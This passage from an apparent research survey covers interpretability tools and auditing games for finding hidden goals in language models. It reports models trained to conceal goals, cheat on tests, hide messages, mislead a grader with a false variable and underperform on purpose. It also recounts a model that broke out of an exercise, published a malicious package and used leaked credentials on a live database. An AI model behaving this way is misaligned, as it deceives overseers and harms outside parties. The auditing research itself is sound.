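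Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat reconstruction as proof, and they advise confirming NLA findings by other means. Šekrst and Geld's stronger objection is that this advice is hardest to follow when auditors most need it. Researchers can check a claim about a rhyme, but when they suspect a real model of hiding a goal, they have no record of its true goal to check against.

That seems slightly too pessimistic, because Šekrst and Geld themselves propose a check that doesn't need such a record. An investigator edits one characterising claim and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the two reconstructions match, the score gives the claim no support. If they differ, the investigator steers the model with the difference between them and checks whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also want reports to list identifying and characterising claims separately,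 and to mark untested characterisations as hypotheses.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces *Concept Lens*, which also separates suggesting phrases from checking them, but does so at an earlier stage. The model proposes phrases such as "black hole", and the method scores each one by comparing its representation with the original activation, regardless of how likely the model was to write it. Researchers can then replace one concept's representation with another's and see whether the answer changes as expected. On questions with an unstated intermediate concept, the best version ranked the right phrase in its top ten 54.5% of the time. Much of the difficulty was in proposing the right phrase, so this method can miss concepts too.

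*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) formalizes the difference between identifying and explaining as two games. In the training game, a speaker describes an activation and a listener rebuilds it from the description. In the oversight game, the listener must choose the true account of an activation from several candidates. Training never compares a true account with a false one, so an NLA could play the training game perfectly and still be little help in the oversight game.

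To test this, Denamganaï used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and gave each candidate account *c* the score

$$s(c) = \cos\left(\mathrm{AR}(c), \mathbf{h}\right)$$

which is higher when the reconstructor turns the account into something closer to the real activation. This should favour the NLA, because the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer, and a human reader would never see **h**. The NLA's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against versions of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it won only 60.2% of the time. That figure comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73%, so it is compatible with guessing.

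The geometry shows why one false word matters so little. The reconstructor's estimate is already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one word moves the estimate by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error. The new error is then roughly

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}$$

so the falsehood adds only about 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees on average. The score therefore tends to prefer a false account in the original words to a true account in new ones. This doesn't appear to be a private code, because a typical paraphrase moved the estimate only 2.1% as far as switching to another activation's description.

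Part of the result could come from Denamganaï's assumption that the NLA's original description is true. Other NLAs for the same model made mostly false claims, and if an edit replaced one false claim with another, even a perfect test of truth would have no basis for ranking the original higher. The experiment also tested only claims about the conversation itself, but an auditor can learn something new from an NLA only about matters that the transcript doesn't settle, such as the model's plans.

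### Better reconstruction, worse auditing

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful description, but improving one may usually improve the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this in three Claude models. As training progressed, the descriptions contained more of the information the researchers were looking for, although some of the gains were small.

Bazzani and Mossing tested it more thoroughly on Qwen3-8B. Mossing was also one of the inventors of the Claude NLAs. They trained four versions of an NLA three times each and ran a set of tests throughout the 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstruction reward kept improving, but the test scores went different ways:

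| What the descriptions should reveal | Average score after step 100 |
|---|---|
| A secret word the model is concealing | Kept rising for most of training |
| A concept that researchers added by steering | Kept rising for most of training |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Roughly flat |
| The age of a blog's author | Roughly flat |
| The period in which a book was written | Fell |
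| A plausible method behind an unexplained maths answer | Fell |

The falling scores are direct evidence that the two aims diverge, because they come from the same NLAs, applied to the same model, while training was improving the NLAs' reconstructions. The descriptions contained useful information at step 100, and later training removed some of it.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this happens because their verbalizer can write at most 150 tokens. If quoting the last few words of a passage reduces the error more than mentioning an algebraic method does, training will replace the method with the quotation. In one experiment, a reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance. An NLA that received the activations from 12 neighbouring tokens explained about 80%, and its descriptions copied an average of 11 consecutive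 tokens from the text.

Denamganaï cites a similar result from Audrey Anurin, who found that reinforcement learning improved reconstruction while the descriptions' success at revealing planted behaviours fell or fluctuated. Two of Bazzani and Mossing's scores kept rising along with reconstruction. But a developer who keeps training until reconstruction stops improving may end up with a worse auditing tool than they had earlier. Scores on tests with known answers would be a better guide to when to stop training.

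To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model judge each description, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Using this reward throughout training made false claims less common, but mainly because the descriptions became vaguer, and so less useful to an investigator. For a notice about Korean classes, the ordinary NLA named the wrong universities, while the NLA trained with the accuracy reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement" that was "likely" at a university. Adding the reward only for a final 50 steps made the claims substantially more accurate with little extra vagueness, though the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts added by steering.

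The new verbalizer uses activations from 28 layers instead of the single layer an ordinary NLA uses, because some secret words were easier to recover from earlier layers. It also receives a learned summary of activations at earlier tokens, which helped it identify when a book was written. With these changes and the brief accuracy reward, it beat the original method on most of the tests.

Another change reduces the work of reading long transcripts. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA to describe the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations, so one description can cover a whole passage. Averaging weakens a signal that appears at a single token, such as a secret word readable mainly at the start of a response. It can strengthen a signal that lasts for a whole passage, as when a model makes up the result of a failed search.

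Torrielli and colleagues reduce the work by describing only selected tokens. In their study of 4.7 million descriptions, a token's place in the conversation was usually a better guide to which tokens to describe than measurements of the model's computation. On three of four datasets, describing 5% of the tokens achieved about 96% of the success rate of describing all of them. The location of the relevant tokens depends on what the auditor is looking for, so someone searching for an unknown problem can't count on so few being enough.

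None of Bazzani and Mossing's changes helped much with the test of misleading hints. For that test, they gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked and then one with a wrong option marked. If it chose the wrong option, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the mistake. The NLA's description had to reveal whether it had, based on the original run alone. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. They cite later work by Karvonen and others in which NLAs and several similar tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. If the information isn't in the activation, improving the description can't recover it, and an investigator will have to remove the hint and run the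 model again to learn what the hint did.

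## Tests on models with planted behaviours

Researchers use auditing games to find out whether their tools would reveal a model's hidden goal. They cannot test for such a goal by deleting it from the prompt and running the model again, as they can with a suspicious hint.

### A model that tries to please its reward model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others at Anthropic described an auditing game. Several later tests have reused its model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with planted behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarise how the red team trained it. The early training text included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper on the biases of reward models. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate,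 but others could hurt people, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. The red team then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

The model has one hidden goal, to exploit the errors of reward models, and dozens of odd habits that follow from it. To win the game, an investigator has to find the goal itself, not just a habit such as putting chocolate in an omelette recipe.

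The red team never trained the model to act on the other five biases, so if it acts on them too, it has probably learned the general goal of pleasing reward models rather than just memorised 47 habits. Anthropic has since repeated the training on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. It reports that tests of generalisation showed the new model had adopted the goal, and that the model did not reveal this goal when testers had only its inputs and outputs.

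Four teams of researchers investigated the original model. Three received its weights and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Those three found the goal, while the team without training data failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that the successful teams relied heavily on the training data.

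The successful teams' tools included SAEs. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the goal by inspecting which features were active. But these teams could also read training documents and test the model's behaviour, so the results of four teams can't show how much the features contributed.

### Automated auditors

A person can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know which behaviour was planted. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), by Trenton Bricken and others, uses AI agents instead, which can start afresh as often as researchers like.

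The investigator agent talks to the model, searches its training data and examines its features. In one example, the features led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a test conversation confirmed it. A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time. Agents tended to stick to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Just four independent attempts would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so much of the gain may come from making more attempts.

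Bricken and the others found that interpretability tools and *semantic search*, which searches training data by meaning, were key to winning. The two may overlap, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in the same work, agents could win with an SAE trained on the planted model's own training data but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents.

The SAE may have worked as an indirect search engine. It had learned units for the contents of the incriminating documents, and the agent used those units to find them. In a real audit, nobody knows which documents are incriminating. A developer could include as much of the training data as possible, but an outsider usually doesn't have it. There may also be no incriminating document, because a model might infer a goal from many texts that never state it.

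Anthropic also notes that its researchers used the same game to develop and test their agents, so the success rates may be too optimistic. It adds that the agents lost track of long investigations in ways that people wouldn't, which makes them an imperfect guide to which tools would help a human auditor.

### Finding the goal without its documents

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with NLAs. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that excluded the invented documents. Both used the same layer, just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it didn't know about the original game. An investigation succeeded if its report established that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

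The SAE had features for single biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. Giving agents the SAE didn't reliably improve their success, whether or not they could also search the training data. Agents with the NLA could succeed without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and then read descriptions of activations from across the answer. Some labelled the behaviour an instance of "known reward model biases", most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. In a separate check with nine prompts, some descriptions named the Oxford study.

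This difference fits how the tools work. An SAE can show "exploiting a reward model" only if it has a unit for that idea, and such a unit would rarely be useful in a dictionary learned from general text. An NLA can express the idea by combining ordinary words.

However, the comparison favoured the NLA in one respect. The researchers built it from copies of the planted model, as they would when auditing a real one, so its starting weights had already been trained on the invented documents. When its output mentioned the Oxford study, it might have decoded that idea from the activation, or it might have decoded only a recipe with chocolate and added the study from its training on the documents. Either would give an auditor a good lead, but only the first would show that the idea was present in the model's activation as it wrote the recipe.

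Results from different layers give some evidence that the NLA was not just repeating memorised information about the study. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. If detecting one of the biases were enough to make a verbalizer repeat what it had memorised, it should have mentioned reward models at that layer too. Earlier research had also found no reward-model features at later layers. A cleaner test would use an NLA built from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had never been trained on the documents.

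The researchers knew which layer to examine because others had already studied this model and knew its secret. Someone auditing a new model might train an NLA on the later layer, find dozens of odd habits and never learn what connects them. Bazzani and Mossing's NLA, which takes in activations from 28 layers, might reduce this risk, but they tested it on a different model and not on this game.

The NLA mostly helped agents connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. An agent that never asked for a recipe would therefore have had less evidence to work with.

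Plain text search was also hard to beat. When agents could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, they often tried a phrase like "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. The NLA didn't help them and was nearly a distraction. Agents with access to all of the training data did worse. They assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there, though the NLA did raise their success rate.

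Text search did well partly because of how the red team planted the goal. Few real flaws will come with documents that list their symptoms and explain their cause. The NLA's success without those documents is therefore more relevant to real audits, although it comes from one model with one goal.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench is much broader. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, all of which play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattering every user, show up in ordinary conversation. Rarer ones include favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and hiding messages about AI welfare in the model's output, which happens only when the context suggests it is writing training data.

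The four versions come from two choices about training. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from invented documents that described it. Many then confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method, supervised fine-tuning, used only examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The other, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used confessions as examples of what to avoid, and its models confessed less.

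The investigator is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is investigating, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is right. This standard is generous, because a real audit report with nine false findings and one true one would cause a lot of trouble. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model in each configuration.

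The best tools changed how the agent prompted the model. In *text completion*, the model continues raw text without the usual chat format. In *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message. In *prefilling*, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. The "scaffolded" versions use another language model to produce many varied prompts for the technique, then return all the results to the agent.

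| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the *logit lens*, which treats a middle-layer activation as if it were the final one to see which words it would make most likely. They helped mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and gone through the weaker training against confession. On these models, the agent's average success rate was 46.9% with white-box tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On models that had learned from conversations and gone through the same weaker training, the two rates were within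 a percentage point. On the KTO models, white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for models trained on conversations.

The average gain also does not show the differences between the tools. Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the strongest, though each beat plain chat on only 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

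The details of the SAE tool may explain some of this. Goodfire had trained the SAEs before anyone planted these behaviours, so none of their units were learned from the planted models or their training documents. That resembles the condition in which agents had failed with an SAE in the earlier game. The researchers also ran the SAEs on 50 general prompts, which might not reveal a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. The result is therefore a fair test of a ready-made SAE, but weaker evidence about one trained for a particular audit.

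SAEs did help in one case, where a model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with the SAE, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

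Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped to find this behaviour. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the model writes the user's part, revealed it in most runs because the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

Black-box methods don't always work well. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which investigators with only black-box access couldn't identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

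### Why useful evidence may not help an agent

Some of the tools produced accurate evidence about the hidden behaviours when tested separately, but didn't help the agent find those behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and trace it to three problems.

Agents often neglect a good tool or use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents with prefilling often started the model's answer with words the model would probably have written anyway, and so missed the chance to elicit an unusual response. Scaffolding avoids both problems by producing the prompts automatically.

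A noisy tool can also draw agents away from better methods. When steered towards honesty, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and agents spent their time on these false leads. Agents that read summaries from Petri questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Many of their questions tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never considered.

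An agent with the right evidence still has to come up with the right hypothesis. One planted model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that contains the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue if you already know about the cheating. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code, and usually missed it. As with the "deception" features in the Secret Hitler game, the label described a topic, and the agent still had to work out what the model was doing with it.

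This problem also occurs with black-box tools. Another model's planted behaviour was to grow more enthusiastic over a conversation. Petri's summaries plainly described this, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a fairly small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Their results are still evidence against judging a tool only by whether its output contains the answer, because someone who already knows the secret will recognise clues that an investigator would miss.

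### Predicting what an edit would change

An auditor who has found a behaviour usually wants to know what caused it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether white-box tools help identify the causes of behaviours that nobody had planted.

In one example, a user asks Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs are named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma's answer gives the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. With the inputs renamed "a" and "b" and the rest of the code unchanged, the mistake appears in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names apparently caused it.

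An automated system produced thousands of such cases:

1. The model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations.
2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours.
3. An agent edits the prompt in different ways, usually 10 to 15 of them, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. The researchers turn some of these results into claims that an edit would substantially change the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by no more than 15.

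Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. It couldn't edit the prompt or change the model's activations, because either would amount to running the experiment.

None of the tools helped predict which claims were true. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the AUC, the score for ranking true claims above false ones, by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings the researchers tried, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The tools also did not help on Qwen3-8B, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for each tool but found none.

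The tools' output changed the predictor's answers, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour itself. But for claims where the edit did change the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time. In the example, a description might mention "max" and "min" and a range of numbers, both of which were already in the conversation shown to the predictor.

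Training Qwen3-8B on the outcomes of many such experiments on itself substantially improved its predictions of the effects of new edits, to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 working from the conversation alone. But Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict Qwen's behaviour equally well from the same data, so there was no sign that Qwen was using special knowledge of its own internal states.

Karvonen and colleagues accept that nobody needs a tool to predict an experiment they could run in a minute. They defend the test as a stand-in for questions that nobody can settle by editing a prompt, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. If a tool can't identify the causes of simple mistakes, there is little reason to trust it on harder questions. But all three tools read activations at particular points, so the result doesn't apply to attribution graphs, or to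 steering, which the rules excluded.

Another defence of the tools is that they suggest causes for investigators to test, even if the tools can't confirm those causes. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that these suggestions are worth much when investigators already have a specific behaviour to explain. They took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to explain something Claude did, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Suggestions are more valuable when nobody knows what behaviour to look for, as in the game with 52 biases, or when there are too many transcripts to read.

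### How the planting changes the result

Tools that helped in auditing games gave no help with natural behaviours. This supports a long-standing objection to model organisms, that training a model narrowly on one odd behaviour may leave traces that a natural flaw wouldn't. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model hiding a secret word. An investigator can look for a concept that is active at the start of the model's answer but appears nowhere in the conversation, which is often the secret word. This strategy also works on the model with the 52 biases. It doesn't work on the randomNum mistake, because the cause already appears in the prompt and only its connection to the mistake is unknown.

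However, the two tests also had different goals. The auditing games were meant to find what was wrong with a model, while the experiments with edited prompts were meant to find what had caused a known behaviour. Comparing them therefore can't show how much of the difference in their results comes from planting.

Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of planting more directly. They gave small models of about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They planted each quirk in several ways and adjusted the training so that different versions of a model showed it about equally often, a control that AuditBench lacks. A difference in how easily a tool found the quirk would then be hard to attribute to the strength of the behaviour.

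Most of the methods added the quirk after the model's ordinary training, as in most auditing games. In a more realistic method, the researchers worked the quirk into the original training data. They changed some of the pairs of better and worse answers used to teach the model people's preferences, then repeated that stage of training. They also trained "student" models on the answers of models that already had a quirk. The table shows how often an activation oracle led an investigator to the right quirk, averaged over the models in each group.

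| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| All methods except learning from another model | 41.1% |
| Changes to the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Learning from another model's answers | 16.3% |
| Learning from a model that had acquired it from preference pairs added afterwards | 6.0% |

The same behaviour, at about the same strength, was several times harder to find when the researchers planted it by training a student model on another model's normal answers instead of using the ordinary method, which relies on invented documents and conversations. This may be because the invented text has an unnatural style that leaves traces the tools can pick up, and the student doesn't inherit those traces.

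The ranking of methods by how easy they made a quirk to find changed between quirks, tools and base models, with no simple pattern. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data, a common way to make planted behaviours more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two and had little effect in four. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation between methods probably isn't just noise.

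These were tiny models with harmless quirks, and tools might do better on larger ones. But results on AuditBench's 70-billion-parameter models also varied greatly with how the models were trained. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, which was trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

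Artificial planting also helps black-box tools. Scaffolded text completion, which has the model continue raw text, succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, with either kind of training against confession. The raw text is much like the documents from which the model learned the behaviour, so the method's lead over white-box tools might be smaller on a model whose flaw had a different origin.

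Planting a behaviour can make a test too hard as well as too easy. The KTO models were trained to resist the kind of questions an auditor would ask, whereas a model with an accidental flaw may not tend to hide it. Even so, success on one kind of planted model is weak evidence that a tool will work elsewhere. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in several ways, including student models, and matching the strength of the behaviour across them. Repeated failure on easy planted models would be more informative than success, because a natural flaw would probably leave fewer traces.

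*Emergent misalignment* is one case between planted and natural behaviour. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as dangerous medical advice, makes it misbehave much more widely. The researchers choose the bad answers but don't directly train the wider misbehaviour. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used NLAs to describe how such models differed from the original model. The NLAs beat a black-box baseline but not the best existing methods for comparing models.

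Investigators can also compare the planted model with the model it started from, which they may not be able to do in practice. In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, this comparison generally gave the strongest results. Tools did worse when they had only the planted model, and SAEs gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. Many frontier models have no obvious clean version to compare with. A developer can use an earlier checkpoint, but the comparison won't reveal a flaw that the checkpoint already had.

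## Audits of real models

Auditors of a real model have no planted answer to check their findings against. They have to confirm each finding in another way, such as tracing it to the training data, changing the model's activations, or rerunning the model on an edited transcript.

### A persona that grows during fine-tuning

A developer that fine-tunes its own model can compare it with the original. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers did this to look for the cause of emergent misalignment in versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad examples such as insecure code. They ran an SAE on the model's activations before and after fine-tuning and looked for features that had become more active. Several seemed to represent unpleasant personas. The feature that most influenced the misbehaviour responded, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters.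 The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

Steering the unit up made the original model give malicious answers, and steering it down in the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. The unit's activity also helped predict which models would misbehave.

Anyone could understand the unit from the quotations, but picking it out of a huge dictionary took specialists, a clean model and a series of steering experiments. The researchers also knew from the start that the model misbehaved and roughly how. The agents in AuditBench had to discover the behaviour themselves, and SAEs helped them much less.

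### Steering a model away from suspicion

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model. The 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was Anthropic's first to include a white-box assessment. Henry recounts that the model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios built to tempt it, but said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. The auditors wanted to know whether it would have behaved as well if it had not suspected a test.

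The auditors looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent its suspicion of being tested. Some were simply the difference between its activations on a sentence introducing a fictional scenario and on one introducing a real scenario. When the auditors steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. With some of the directions, it also began to take the harmful action, in up to 8–9% of cases, though in most settings the rate was between 0 and 5%. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

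The highest figure comes from the worst of several settings, so it probably overstates the typical effect. Even then, the steered model took the harmful action no more often than its predecessor, which did so about 11% of the time. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. A direction built from "fictional" and "real" might also change how much weight the model gives to consequences, whether or not it identifies the scenario as a test.

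An outsider can easily understand this result, because it is a rate of bad behaviour under two conditions and the auditors built some of the directions from plain English sentences. The auditors needed access to the weights to produce it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put this work first among the case studies that had influenced his thinking about how to do interpretability.

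### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language, and the auditors didn't know why. In one prompt that got a Russian reply, a mention of vodka seemed the obvious cause, but the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne". An NLA's descriptions had mentioned Russian even at tokens before "vodka".

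The researchers then examined five transcripts in which the model switched into Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the NLA descriptions named each language. In every transcript, the descriptions named the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote any of it. They hardly ever named other foreign languages, so the NLA wasn't mentioning languages at random. The model seemed fixed on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue.

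That pattern suggested a mistake in the training data, where someone might have translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Training on such pairs would reward a model for guessing a user's "real" language from tiny cues. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this mistake.

Finding the faulty data is good confirmation because the researchers had predicted what it would look like. Retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the problem. A layperson could follow the main evidence, since it consists of English descriptions that mention Russian and training examples with an English question and a Russian answer. It also helped that nobody had to choose the concept in advance, because an auditor would have had little reason to build a probe for "this English speaker is secretly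 Russian".

### The calculator that returned 492

Automated tests of Opus 4.6 had also shown that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. It had been told that tool outputs were hidden from the user, but also that it should report results accurately.

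An auditor could not tell from the transcript alone whether Claude misread the tool's output, trusted its own arithmetic, or intended to deceive the user about what the tool had returned. The auditor would treat these cases very differently.

The NLA's descriptions led the researchers to hypothesize that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later went back to that stored answer. The descriptions also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that Claude noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive.

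They then built an attribution graph to test the account. It showed features for "ends with 91" active while Claude was still reading the problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" active on the tool's output, so Claude had taken in the tool's result. Claude's own earlier calculation influenced the final answer more strongly than the tool's result did.

The two methods work well with the NLA first, because an attribution graph is hard to use without some idea of what to look for. Here the NLA descriptions supplied that idea, and the graph provided a check on it. The graph's features came from a different training process, so they would be unlikely to reproduce something the NLA had made up. A non-expert could understand the NLA descriptions and the graph's labels, but it would take a specialist to judge whether the graph's links were strong enough to support the conclusion.

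The graph supports only one part of the account, that Claude calculated the answer early and relied on it. The only evidence about whether Claude intended to deceive is that the NLA's output didn't mention deception earlier. This evidence is weak because its output also omitted Claude's suspicion of a test at tokens right next to the passage where Claude voiced it. Researchers could also test the account of the arithmetic more rigorously, with an intervention like the swap of Texas for California. If suppressing the "ends with 91" features made Claude report 492, there would be little doubt about where its answer came from.

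### A variable meant for the grader

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview first reported a case in which the model, during training, was told not to use macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code) in a task. It used one anyway and put a variable at the top of its script declaring that it had not. The model's written output didn't give a motive, so the auditors used an NLA to look for one. The NLA's output mentioned a grader and described the variable as a trick to mislead it.

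Anyone who read the script could have noticed that the variable was false, so the NLA added only the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed up with the experiment on odd and even numbers, in which replacing "reward" with "penalty" in a description changed Opus 4.6's answers. That experiment makes it more plausible that NLAs can detect thoughts about grading, but it used a different model and task. To test the motive, investigators could rerun the transcript with a clear statement that nobody will grade the script, and check whether the false variable disappears.

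In its summary for general readers, Anthropic says that NLAs "revealed" the model was thinking about how to avoid detection, though "suggested" would be closer to the evidence. The descriptions are so easy to read that this distinction can get lost when a technical paper is summarized.

### Whether Mythos 5 believed its own story

In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described Mythos 5's behaviour in alignment tests as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Later in 2026, Anthropic found much worse behaviour when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It considered the incident involving Mythos 5 the most worrying.

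In the exercise, Mythos 5's task was to attack a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it kept writing that the internet was simulated.

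In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. It now says it shouldn't have made such a strong claim about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. To check the belief in other ways, the investigators asked the model follow-up questions, reran it from edited transcripts and examined its activations. One of their white-box tools, the *template lens*, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in ordinary text. An activation that resembles those before "perhaps" may indicate doubt even if the model doesn't write the word.

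| What the investigators measured | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs recognised as coming from real systems | 79%, by fresh copies of the model that saw one output at a time | Clearly recognised at 1% of actions in the original run |
| Answers that admitted possible real-world harm | 27%, when told the answer was private | 13%, otherwise |
| Token positions where the template lens indicated uncertainty | 11.6%, where the model called the environment simulated | 8.2%, in a matched control |

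The fresh copies' judgements show that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but during the run it explained it away, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. The difference in the template lens results is small by comparison.

Reruns gave the most useful evidence about whether the model's stated belief affected its behavior. Just before the model committed to uploading the package, the investigators added signs that the systems were real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went beyond its permitted environment in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. It gave up its original route to the upload only when the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

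Momentum also seemed to matter. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came right before the next action, but only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between.

The NLA evidence is harder to interpret. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions contained some sign that the environment was real, although the surrounding text didn't. For example, while the model wrote about a simulated payment page, the NLA description referred to a real one. The model may have been suppressing a belief that the page was real. But the page was in fact real and presumably looked real, so the description may reflect its appearance rather than the model's conclusion about it. The 19% would be more informative if compared with the rate for a model in a convincing simulation.

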